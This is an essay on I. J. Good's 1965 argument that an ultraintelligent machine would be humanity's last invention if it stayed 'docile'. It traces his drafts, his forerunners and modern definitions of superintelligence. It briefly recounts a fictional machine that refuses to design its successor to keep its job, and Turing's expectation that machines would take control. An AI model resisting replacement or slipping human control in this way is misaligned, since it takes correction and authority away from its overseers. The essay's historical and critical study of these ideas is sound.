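# I. J. Good's "last invention" claim and its revival by AI company leaders

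## Who I. J. Good was and what he claimed in 1965

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) argued that a machine more intelligent than any human being would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed under control. Such a machine, he reasoned, could design machines better than itself, and machine intelligence would then rise far beyond the human level. This "last invention" claim took up one paragraph of a long technical paper, but it has since become a fixture of writing about artificial intelligence (AI). In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat calls it a proof that discussions of the subject rarely leave out.

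### The argument in four parts

Good begins his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to far outperform the best humans in every intellectual field. A machine that outdid every physicist at physics but wrote poor poetry would not qualify.

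Good infers from the definition that such a machine "could design even better machines". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at design. The inference depends mostly on the word "all" in the definition and on Good's unstated assumption that people designed the first such machine. If they did, a better designer than any of them ought to be able to improve on what they made. The argument still has a small gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large team would presumably build it. A machine could outdo each member of a team without outdoing the team as a whole.

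Good then predicts that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", his term for the rapid rise in machine ability once machines design better machines, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. This goes further than saying that a machine could design a better one. An explosion also requires that this ability be used repeatedly, with gains that do not shrink from one generation of machines to the next. Good considers the possibility that a machine would not use the ability. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he replies that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He gives no argument that the gains would keep coming, only his assertion that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

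Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". "Last-invention thesis" is a later label for this conclusion, and the proviso can be called the docility condition. Good predicts only that people will no longer "need" to invent, not that they will stop. The docility condition requires the machine to tell people how to control it, not that they already know how. The machine will do this only if it is already fairly docile, and the passage does not explain how anyone would make it so.

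Good leaves out the condition when he repeats the claim in the paper's conclusions. There he says it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and that it will be the last invention people need to make. The omission doesn't mean he thought control was unimportant. A few paragraphs after stating the condition, he puts an enormous value on the machine "although the sign is uncertain", and he allows that the human race may become redundant. Some later writers also leave out the condition. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry in History of Information's online timeline, quotes the famous paragraph but puts a full stop after "ever make", where Good has a comma and then the condition. Barrat also cuts the sentence short when he first quotes it, but he later restores the ending and complains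 that other writers omit it.

### Good's life and work

Good grew up in London, the son of Jewish immigrants. His father had left tsarist-ruled Poland at about seventeen and became a dealer in antique jewellery. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), an interview with the statistician David Banks, Good recalled lying in bed with diphtheria at the age of nine and working out that no ratio of whole numbers equals the square root of 2. He won the Cambridgeshire chess championship in 1939 and took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. His chess helped him get into Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, which liked to hire chess players. One of his interviewers was Hugh Alexander, twice British chess champion.

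He arrived at Bletchley on 27 May 1941 and joined Hut 8, which worked on the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. Alan Turing, the mathematician whose prewar work had laid the foundations of computer science, led the hut. Good became its main statistician. He used Bayesian methods, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that each new piece of evidence raises or lowers. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a codebreaker can keep a running score for each guess about the machine's settings. Good came to call the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence.

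Good told Banks that one of his first contributions was almost embarrassingly simple. His colleagues were recording these scores to one decimal place in a unit called the deciban. Good proposed rounding to the nearest half deciban, which made most scores single digits, and worked out that this would lose very little information. He reckoned that the change must have saved half the labour of the procedure.

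In 1943 Good moved to a section under the mathematician Max Newman that attacked a different German cipher, used for teleprinter traffic. Newman had decided that much of the skilled hand work on it was mechanical and that a machine should do it. This eventually led to Colossus, a large electronic computer with about 2,500 valves, built for codebreaking and not quite general-purpose. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) claims to have produced more than half of the theory for using it. Barrat suggests that this experience influenced the 1965 paper, since a man who had seen machines help win a war might expect a cleverer machine to rescue humanity again. That may be right, but it is Barrat's conjecture, and he concedes that Good's work at Bletchley did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

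After the war Good lectured at Manchester University, where Newman was organising the construction of a computer, and then spent eleven years at Government Communications Headquarters, the British signals intelligence agency. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference, a field he developed largely in his spare time while most statisticians rejected it.

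Good most likely wrote the 1965 paper in the United States. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964. His curriculum vitae lists him in those years as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body working for the government, and a footnote in the paper thanks one of its typists. He had tried out the material in two talks, at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Thirty years later he was still reluctant to discuss his work for the institute. Accounts of the paper usually place him at Oxford because he signed it from Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in nearby Chilton, where he held a joint post from 1964 to 1967. In 1967 he moved to what is now Virginia Tech, where he stayed for the rest of his career.

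### What computers could do at the time

No machine around 1960 came close to the one Good defined. The most impressive programs each did one thing. In 1959, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who had programmed it, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, and had to learn how much weight to give each one. This was a real case of a machine outdoing its maker, but only at one game. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work left the false impression that draughts was a solved game, and researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years.

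Another program, the Logic Theory Machine, proved simple theorems in logic. According to *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described it in a 1956 paper, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in a 1958 paper. The perceptron was an early artificial neural network, a set of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. It could learn to recognise simple visual patterns.

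IBM hired Good for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate Rosenblatt's perceptron. He told Banks that the perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb "provoked" him to write about ultraintelligent machines, the subject of the 1965 paper. He came to think that neural networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. He expected the machine to learn partly by reinforcement, in which rewards strengthen whatever led to success and penalties weaken whatever led to failure, and he compared its schooling to a child's.

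Good recognized the limits of the computers he knew. A machine could already store ten million statements, which he estimated was more than anyone can learn in a lifetime, but it could not recall the relevant one nearly as easily as a person could. He thought machines were faster and more accurate than human chess players but less imaginative. Until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, he thought, people and computers working closely together would perhaps do the best intellectual work. He described the effort to build such a machine as being in its early stages and did not promise a design for one.

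### A few paragraphs in a paper about memory and meaning

dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, a bibliographic listing, gives Good's chapter pages 31 to 88 of the volume, 58 pages in all. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of them. Most of the others deal with how a brain, or a machine built somewhat like one, could store meanings and recall them. Good compares remembering a name to finding a document in a library by its index terms, and he spends some twenty pages on a modified version of Hebb's theory that groups of brain cells acting together, called cell assemblies, embody ideas.

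His argument about meaning is typical of these pages. Suppose a hundred different sentences can express each proposition a person knows. If the brain stored every sentence separately, it would need 10,000 links to connect two propositions in memory, one from each of the hundred sentences for the first to each of the hundred for the second. Storing only the meaning, and forgetting the wording, would take a single link. Good concluded that, for the same reason, an ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings.

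Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, so before discussing how to build one economically he had to explain why anyone should pay for it. The famous last-invention paragraph is part of that explanation. It is probably brief because he was introducing a study of the brain and of information retrieval; in a paper about the intelligence explosion itself, he might have defended each step. He was serious about the claim, though. In the paper's first sentence he says that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he writes that his remarks about its social effects, though they may look fanciful, seem to him "very real and urgent".

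Present-day discussions of the passage use newer terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary widely. Superintelligence means intelligence far above the human level in practically all fields. It is closer to Good's term, because a machine that only matched people would be an AGI but not ultraintelligent. Good thought the gap between the two was small, and guessed that doubling the cost of a human-level machine might be enough to close it. The singularity, a word used in several senses, is the period of radical change that some writers expect around the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. History of Information credits Good with originating that concept. According to Barrat, he never used the term, although in 1974 he co-wrote a book with "singularity" in its title, where the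 word has a technical meaning from probability theory.

In 1965, Good presented the intelligence explosion as an idea he had already written about, referring readers to three earlier pieces of his own. He also remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point, which leaves open how much of the idea was originally his. Another question is whether each step of his argument holds, from the definition to an invention that would be the last. The people who now run AI companies make promises that sound much like Good's, so it matters whether they are claiming the same thing and whether they keep his condition.

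## How the idea formed before 1965

Good developed his 1965 argument over about fourteen years. In 1965 he referred readers to three earlier pieces: a book review from 1951, a lecture he gave at IBM in 1958 and an essay from 1962. The central step, in which a machine designs a better machine, first appears in the lecture. None of the three contains the words "last invention". Other writers put forward parts of the argument during those years, and a science fiction story from 1932 already contained most of it.

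### The review of 1951

Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, reviewed the British physicist Douglas Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a short book of lectures. Most of the review concerns practical matters, such as whether computers would keep using binary or change to decimal. Towards the end, Good considers whether anyone would build machines that "think for themselves", a question on which Hartree had kept an open mind. Good took this to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. He argued that if future machines could do that, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, because it was a matter of finding a suitable program and putting some random numbers in the store.

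Good then added his own speculation that a machine that was nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". If it "could do its own programming", it would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior. He stopped there, remarking that such thoughts would not suit the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book.

Good's 1951 review contains less of the idea than his later reference to it suggests. He doesn't predict an explosion or say that people could stop inventing. His remark about programming comes closest, but the reasoning is reversed. In the review, he treats the ability to program itself as the point at which a machine overtakes people, whereas in 1965 he starts with a machine that has already overtaken them and infers that it can design machines. Good did not write in 1951 that a machine able to write its own programs might write better and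 better ones, though a reader who knows the later paper can easily read that idea into the review.

### The IBM lecture of 1958

On 17 December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Nearly all of its seventeen pages are about nerve cells and Rosenblatt's perceptron.

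One passage on learning bears on self-improvement. Good says an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. Its method of making those modifications is also a procedure, which he calls type II, and the organisation can learn to improve that too, and so on upwards. He also suggests that an automaton able to tell when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so sometimes improve without responding to the outside world. Good does not connect these ways for one machine to get better at learning with the machines that design other machines at the end of the lecture.

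Good discusses those machines in the second-last paragraph. He writes that once someone has designed a machine that is "good enough", it can be put to work "designing an even better machine", and at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. He says this could lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the matter, so he thinks it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

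Most of the 1965 argument already appears here, six years earlier. Good goes even further about human effort, saying that people need not work at all, while in 1965 he says only that they need not invent. The weak point is that he doesn't say what the machine must be "good enough" at. If he means good enough to design a better machine, then the first step is true by definition and gives no reason to expect such a machine.

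The idea can be reliably dated only to the printed paper of June 1959. Good based the paper on his December 1958 lecture, so his audience probably heard the passage then, but he could have added it afterward.

### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good returned to the subject in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited with two colleagues. This time he described a way to build the machine. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". By latent intelligence he seems to have meant a capacity to learn, since the next steps in his plan depend on education.

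He thought that if engineers could build the lizard, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then give them "the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one.

The plan assumes that the time evolution took over each stage is a rough guide to how hard that stage is to engineer. If so, reaching the lizard stage is most of the work, and getting from the baby to Newton adds little. Good gives no argument for this assumption, and it could easily be wrong, since natural selection does not favour the shortest route to intelligence. In a note, he considers whether human intelligence is limited because a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, but he finds other explanations more acceptable.

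The instruction to teach the machine how it was built makes Good's argument more believable, but he left it out of both the 1959 and the 1965 versions. Even a brilliant machine would be no use for designing computers if it knew nothing about them. Good's machine learns computer design from the people who built it, and it starts from a design that already works.

Good writes in 1962 that once the machine is designing others, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In a note, he defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This definition compares the speed of science with its past speed and does not require the speed to keep rising, so one very good machine or a single round of redesign could satisfy it. In 1965 Good writes instead of an explosion in intelligence, which suggests a series of machines, each more intelligent than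 the last.

Good was also more cautious here about what would be left for people to do. He expected fields such as medicine to advance enormously from one month to the next, but said only that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". An editor of the volume, who signed himself "A. Ed.", doubted even that. In a bracketed note at the end of the essay, an early reply to the last-invention thesis, he objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. In some fields human scientists might even keep an advantage, because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. His example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

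In the essay, Good also gave an early version of his reply about a machine that refuses to design its own replacement. He wrote that people could let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

### Bowden's objection

The second of the two talks behind the 1965 paper took place in January 1963. Good titled the printed version *The Relevance of Semantics to the Economical Construction of an Artificial Intelligence*, so the explosion was probably not its main subject. But around this time he was encountering people who had overlooked the possibility of an explosion. In August 1962 the British physicist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. A speaker at the January meeting made a similar remark.

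Good reports both in the 1965 paper as evidence that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'". He agreed with Bowden that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad bargain, but answered that twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent machine, and the explosion would follow. The exchange may explain why the claim is much sharper in 1965 than in the earlier texts. In 1959 and 1962 he had mentioned the explosion in passing as a consequence of success, but by 1965 he needed it to justify the expense.

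### Forerunners in satire and fiction

Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. He mentioned one story without giving its title or author. The oldest likely forerunner is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it in June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius". Butler observed that machines had advanced rapidly while animals and plants changed slowly. He wrote that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. Over the ages, he wrote, people would become the inferior race and stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people.

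Butler therefore had the idea, a century before Good, that machines would surpass their makers. He did not think that machines would improve each other. In his scheme, people choose which machines to keep and develop, and this choice has the role that natural selection has among animals. He first says that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands, then allows that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, and notes that some machinery already helps to make other machinery. Human invention also remains necessary in the letter. More and more people spend their lives developing machines, and Butler regards this as a form of slavery. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

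Butler later used the letter as the starting point for a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), and recalls in a preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel is set in an imaginary country whose people have destroyed their more recent machines because they feared the machines would one day replace them. Its argument is longer and funnier than the letter's, but people are still the ones who invent the machines.

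In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story from the American magazine *Amazing Stories*, machines design their own successors. It is set in the twenty-sixth century, when machines do all productive work and most of the two million remaining people play games. Invaders from another star arrive with a ray that kills everything alive but leaves machines unharmed. To find a defence, the machines build a new kind of brain, F-1, and fill it with all the science that people and machines have accumulated. F-1 builds a smaller and more powerful machine, F-2, and wrecks its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing because "my type is better", breaks it up, and builds more machines.

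All this happens in about a day. In the story, machines surpass people, machines design better machines, and progress suddenly speeds up, which is most of what Good would argue. The main difference is the role of people. Campbell's machines reason without error but slowly, while people have an illogical imagination that can leap to the answer. F-1 starts from an idea about the hydrogen atom that came from a human scientist named Roal, and it admits that it followed his thoughts slowly and found him right. People in the story are mostly idle but still supply the decisive invention. In a later part, Roal and one companion are the only people left in the solar system with the machines.

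It is unclear from Good's texts whether he had read it. The story he mentions in 1965 must be a different one, because its machine refuses to design a better machine for fear of losing its job, whereas F-1 sacrifices itself to design one. Campbell later published *The Machine*, the first of three linked stories, in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart.

### Forerunners among scientists

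Turing came close to part of the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave in about 1951. It was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme on which a panel discussed the guest's presentation. Newman, who had led Good's section at Bletchley Park, was a regular member. Turing thought that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon overtake people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, and referred to Butler's *Erewhon*. But he did not suggest that machines would design better machines. He also said that intellectuals might fear for their jobs but would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

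Good doesn't cite this talk in any of his texts. But in the 1951 review he credits Turing with giving some attention to machines that think for themselves, and in 1962 he begins with Turing's 1950 article on whether a computer could think. In that article Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, so Good's plan to school a machine like a baby was not original.

In 1952 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a proposal by the mathematician John von Neumann for machines that make better machines. Von Neumann argued that a sufficiently complex machine is not limited, as simple machines seem to be, to making things simpler than itself. He imagined a general-purpose computer joined to a device for assembling parts and another for copying its program. The combined machine could build a duplicate of itself, give it a copy of the program and release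 it. In McCulloch's account such a machine could also learn, and could therefore make other machines better adapted to their environment.

This gives a reason to believe that a machine can produce another at least as complex as itself, and Good never gives one. But the machines in McCulloch's account adapt to their surroundings as living things do, and he does not claim that they would become more intelligent than people or that their improvement would speed up.

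In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a design for what he called an intelligence-amplifier. He treated problem-solving as selection, which meant picking a good answer from many possible ones. Ashby argued that a machine could multiply a person's power of selection as an engine multiplies a worker's strength, and so find answers its designer could not. People would still decide what counted as a good answer. He did not argue that this would lead to a chain of ever better machines. Good certainly knew *Automata Studies*, the volume in which the design appeared, because he cites von Neumann's chapter from it in the IBM lecture.

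Von Neumann seems to have thought about runaway progress without connecting it to intelligent machines. In a 1958 memorial article, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technological progress, which appeared to be approaching a singularity in human history beyond which life as people knew it could not continue. The word "singularity" and the idea of a break in history are therefore older than Good's paper, although History of Information credits Good with the concept.

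The table compares the forerunners with Good's four versions on the parts of the argument that matter most.

| Text | Machines surpass people | Machines design machines | Progress accelerates | People need no longer invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes, over ages | Not yet; people do it | Machines advance much faster than living things | No |
| Campbell, 1932 | Yes, except in imagination | Yes, one after another | Yes, within a day | Not quite; a man has the key idea |
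| Turing, about 1951 | Yes, probably soon | No | Only as a quick overtaking | No |
| McCulloch, 1952 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ashby, 1956 | Yes, at finding answers | No chain of machines | No | No |
| Von Neumann, reported in 1958 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Good, 1951 | Perhaps | Only their own programs | No | No |
| Good, 1959 | Implied | Yes | Yes, an "explosion" | Yes, and they need not work |
| Good, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in science | Not stated; scientists may "take a back seat" |
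| Good, 1965 | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes, in intelligence | Yes, if the machine is docile |

### What was new in Good

None of the ideas in the first three columns originated with Good. Butler had described machines overtaking people, von Neumann had described machines that build machines, and both had some notion of accelerating change. The idea in the last column is closer to being Good's own, though Campbell had already imagined a world in which hardly anyone needed to work. Good's remark about science fiction was therefore fair, and by making it he conceded that the point was not new in fiction.

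Good was the first of these writers to join the ideas into an argument and put it forward as a serious forecast. Turing had written about machines overtaking people and McCulloch about machines making better machines, but neither used one idea to explain the other. In his 1959 IBM paper, Good argued that machines would take over science because they could design better machines, and that people would then no longer need to work on scientific problems. If anyone deserves credit for the intelligence explosion as a scientific speculation, Good does, for this paper rather than the 1951 review that he later listed first.

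The famous 1965 paragraph added the terms "ultraintelligent machine" and "intelligence explosion", the phrase about the last invention, and the final form of the docility condition. An earlier, rougher version of that condition was the 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings. The most important addition was the definition of the machine as one that surpasses everyone at everything. In 1959 Good had simply supposed that somebody would build a machine "good enough" at design. By 1965 he could deduce its skill at design from the definition, which made the argument look much more like a proof. But the argument now depended on a machine that met a far more demanding requirement than being good at designing machines.

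## What Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine

Good's 1965 definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. The next step of his argument, that such a machine could design better machines, depends only on its skill at machine design. A machine that designed computers better than anyone alive but was bad at law, chess and poetry would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could still design a better machine.

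Good's definition was therefore broader than this step required. He could have defined the machine as one that surpasses everyone at designing intelligent machines and drawn the same conclusion. The broad definition also makes some evidence look more relevant than it is. For instance, a machine's skill at writing poetry has no obvious bearing on whether it can improve on its own design.

The broad version has some merit, because design may not be a separate skill. Someone who designs a new kind of computer uses physics, mathematics and a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Good thought it very possible that scientific imagination requires natural language or something like it. If so, a machine that surpassed every designer would probably surpass people at much else. Good doesn't make this argument himself, though, and Samuel's draughts program had already shown that a machine can acquire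 at least one skill without the rest.

The word "far" causes a different problem. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nothing can far surpass perfect play, so on a literal reading no machine could be ultraintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, avoids this by requiring a machine to be either much better than all humans in a domain or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. Good could accept this change for games, but for machine design it reveals an assumption that the first ultraintelligent machine would be well short of the best possible one. If it were already close to the best, even a perfect designer could not improve on it much.

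### Superintelligence and AGI

The nearest modern equivalent of Good's term is superintelligence as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it. Wikipedia quotes his definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows for a few weak spots, and "of interest" excludes trivial activities such as noughts and crosses. The definition still requires great breadth, so the chess program Fritz does not meet it.

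A third standard is AGI, which Demis Hassabis discusses with his interviewer, James Manyika, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". This is a higher standard than it sounds, because he means everything that human brains have managed, including the work of the greatest artists and scientists. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another is whether it could invent a game as elegant as Go. He would want several examples of this kind, followed by exhaustive testing for flaws.

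To meet Hassabis's standard for AGI, a machine would have to match the best people in every field but not surpass any of them. His AGI is thus about as broad as Good's ultraintelligent machine but need not be as capable.

All three definitions are hard to apply to the leading AI systems of 2026, which can solve mathematical problems that defeat nearly everyone and still fail at much easier tasks. Hassabis said that Google's Deep Think model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but that current systems could still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone phrased the question slightly differently. He also thought they lacked true creativity, meaning the ability to come up with a conjecture worth proving.

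Developers may since have fixed any particular mistake. But a system that leads on hard mathematics and is weak elsewhere is not an AGI in Hassabis's sense, because he requires consistency across the whole range of human abilities. It also fails Good's definition, since a single important activity at which some person could still keep up would disqualify it. Bostrom's definition is more forgiving, and the verdict depends on how many weaknesses a system has and how much they matter, but a system that excels only at mathematics clearly fails this definition too.

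Good's argument depends on whether such a system could design a better AI system. Researchers can't infer this from any of these verdicts and have to measure it separately, because the system might fail all three definitions and still be able to design a better one.

### The machine Good expected

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, based on the number and speed of neurons in the brain. The cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, has about five billion neurons, or nerve cells, each with thousands of connections. He thought electronic components would probably become about a million times as fast as neurons, but a machine that did one thing at a time would have to simulate the neurons one after another. Five billion divided by a million is 5,000, so by a simple calculation that Good leaves to the reader, such a machine would still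 be thousands of times slower than the brain. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of parts working at once.

Good wasn't certain of this. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may do much of its work several times to guard against errors, and a machine made of reliable parts could avoid this repetition.

Good suggested connecting many of the artificial neurons by radio, giving each a tiny transmitter and receiver with a range much smaller than the machine. Two neighbouring neurons would be in contact if they used the same or nearly the same frequency. More accurate tuning would strengthen the connection, so rewarding the machine for a success would mean improving the tuning of its receivers.

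The network would work closely with an ordinary computer and a large, slow information store. In the 1958 lecture, Good had proposed giving the computer the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed and leaving to partly random networks the things people do unconsciously, which are hard to turn into instructions. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to draw it. He liked randomness because a large enough random network would contain every smaller network the machine might need.

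Good also thought that money could make up for a lack of ingenuity. In the 1965 paper he guesses that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and that a much more careless design with ten thousand times as many components might do equally well.

Good said in 1962 that the machine's education would begin with demonstration, rewards and penalties and move on to conversation. By 1965 he wanted it to have sight, touch and perhaps artificial limbs, because its inputs and outputs would need to make intuitive sense to a human teacher. It would also have to handle ordinary language with great ease, so that the teacher could instruct it quickly and later learn from it.

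### The subassembly theory

Good started from Hebb's cell assemblies to explain how such a network might remember and understand. A cell assembly is a group of neurons that together embody an idea, often a word or a familiar phrase. It is active for about half a second and suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex, so only one assembly can dominate at a time. A sentence that takes ten seconds to say corresponds to about twenty assemblies in a row.

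Good used subassemblies to explain how people keep hold of a sentence when each word drives out the one before. A subassembly is a smaller and more tightly connected group of neurons within an assembly. When the assembly tires and breaks up, several of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, without dominating the cortex. Together with the current assembly and sensory input, they determine which assembly fires next. The more subassemblies two ideas share, the more strongly one calls up the other.

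Good illustrates this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit just spoken can't determine the next one, because the same digit is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch to be recited, the last six digits always determine the next. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. Each digit's subassemblies die out one by one, so those still active at any moment record the recent digits and their order, which is enough to determine the next assembly.

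Good also estimated that one word occupies about one thirtieth of the cortex, though he called the result not much better than a guess. Each neuron would belong to many assemblies, much as a hole in a punched card can help to code many different index terms. Such cards allow the greatest variety when half the positions have holes, so Good supposed that twenty ideas, a number he took from the game of twenty questions, would together take up half the cortex. If each idea takes a random share *a*, then (1 − *a*)²⁰ = ½, and *a* is about one thirtieth.

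In Good's theory, the meaning of a statement to the person or machine that hears it is the difference it makes to what they go on to think. Physically, the meaning consists of the subassemblies that the statement leaves active. Good offered a formula as a first approximation. For a given thought, it divides the probability that the thought comes next if the hearer has learned that the statement is true by the probability if the hearer has learned that it is false, then takes the logarithm. The meaning is the whole collection of these numbers, for every possible next thought, every preceding train of thought and every frame of mind.

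Each number is a weight of evidence, the quantity Good had used as a codebreaker. A statement and its denial have exactly opposite meanings. Good compared "true" with "false" rather than with "not yet told" because he didn't want the meaning to depend on what the hearer already believed.

People can also connect words that they have never seen together. Someone who knows that "bus" goes with "fare" can see that "ferry" does too. Good proposed that the brain groups words that tend to occur with the same other words, and forms a new assembly to represent the group, in this case "vehicle". He considered ensuring that an artificial network would do this one of the most vital design problems.

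Good admitted that all this was speculative. He wanted the theory to lend some support to his belief that a network could learn meanings through reinforcement. If it could, its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning before they began.

### What later systems bore out

Nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine yet, so Good's forecast of what the first one will be like is untested. On the main point, though, AI developers have taken the approach he expected. Hassabis has no doubt that foundation models, which are large neural networks with many uses, will be a central part of any future AGI, although he thinks a few more breakthroughs may be needed. These models learned ordinary language without anyone first working out a complete theory of meaning, and they run on chips that perform many calculations at once.

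AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a Go world champion in 2016, resembles Good's pairing of a network with a computer. As Hassabis describes it, AlphaGo had learned a model of which moves were plausible, and it searched only the most promising lines of play for the best move. The learned model is close to what Good meant by unconscious thought, and the search is close to what he wanted to leave to the computer.

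Good's engineering details were less accurate. Artificial neurons do not signal to each other by radio. In most systems they are numbers in a computer's memory rather than separate objects, so strengthening a connection means changing a number. Training also differs from what he described. Reinforcement plays a large part, but the models learn mostly from enormous amounts of recorded material, without limbs or a teacher talking to them. Hassabis mentions Veo 3, a video model that learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow, by training on a few billion videos.

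Good was also wrong, so far, about how suddenly useful machines would appear. In the 1958 lecture he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size, and that the world would then pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. AI became useful long before it became general. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which models only biological molecules, has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins.

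In 1962, Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, he wrote, people might have to be content with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. These machines would also translate, compose music and write poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

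### A machine worth a million Keyneses

Good cited Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million (£10¹¹) to the world, and used that amount as a unit for valuing an ultraintelligent machine. The machine would by definition be worth far more than Keynes. Good thought that a million times as much, a "megakeynes" (£10¹⁷), might not be extravagant, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a "millikeynes" (£10⁸).

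A gamble breaks even when the prize multiplied by the chance of winning equals the stake. With Good's stake of 10⁸ and prize of 10¹⁷, that chance is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. An online transcription of the paper garbles Good's own figure as "108" and adds a reminder to check the superscript. The 10⁻⁹ here is calculated from his two sums, and he may have printed something slightly different.

By this reasoning, almost any serious attempt would be worth the money. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any project whose backers claimed a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, and nobody can estimate a chance that small with confidence.

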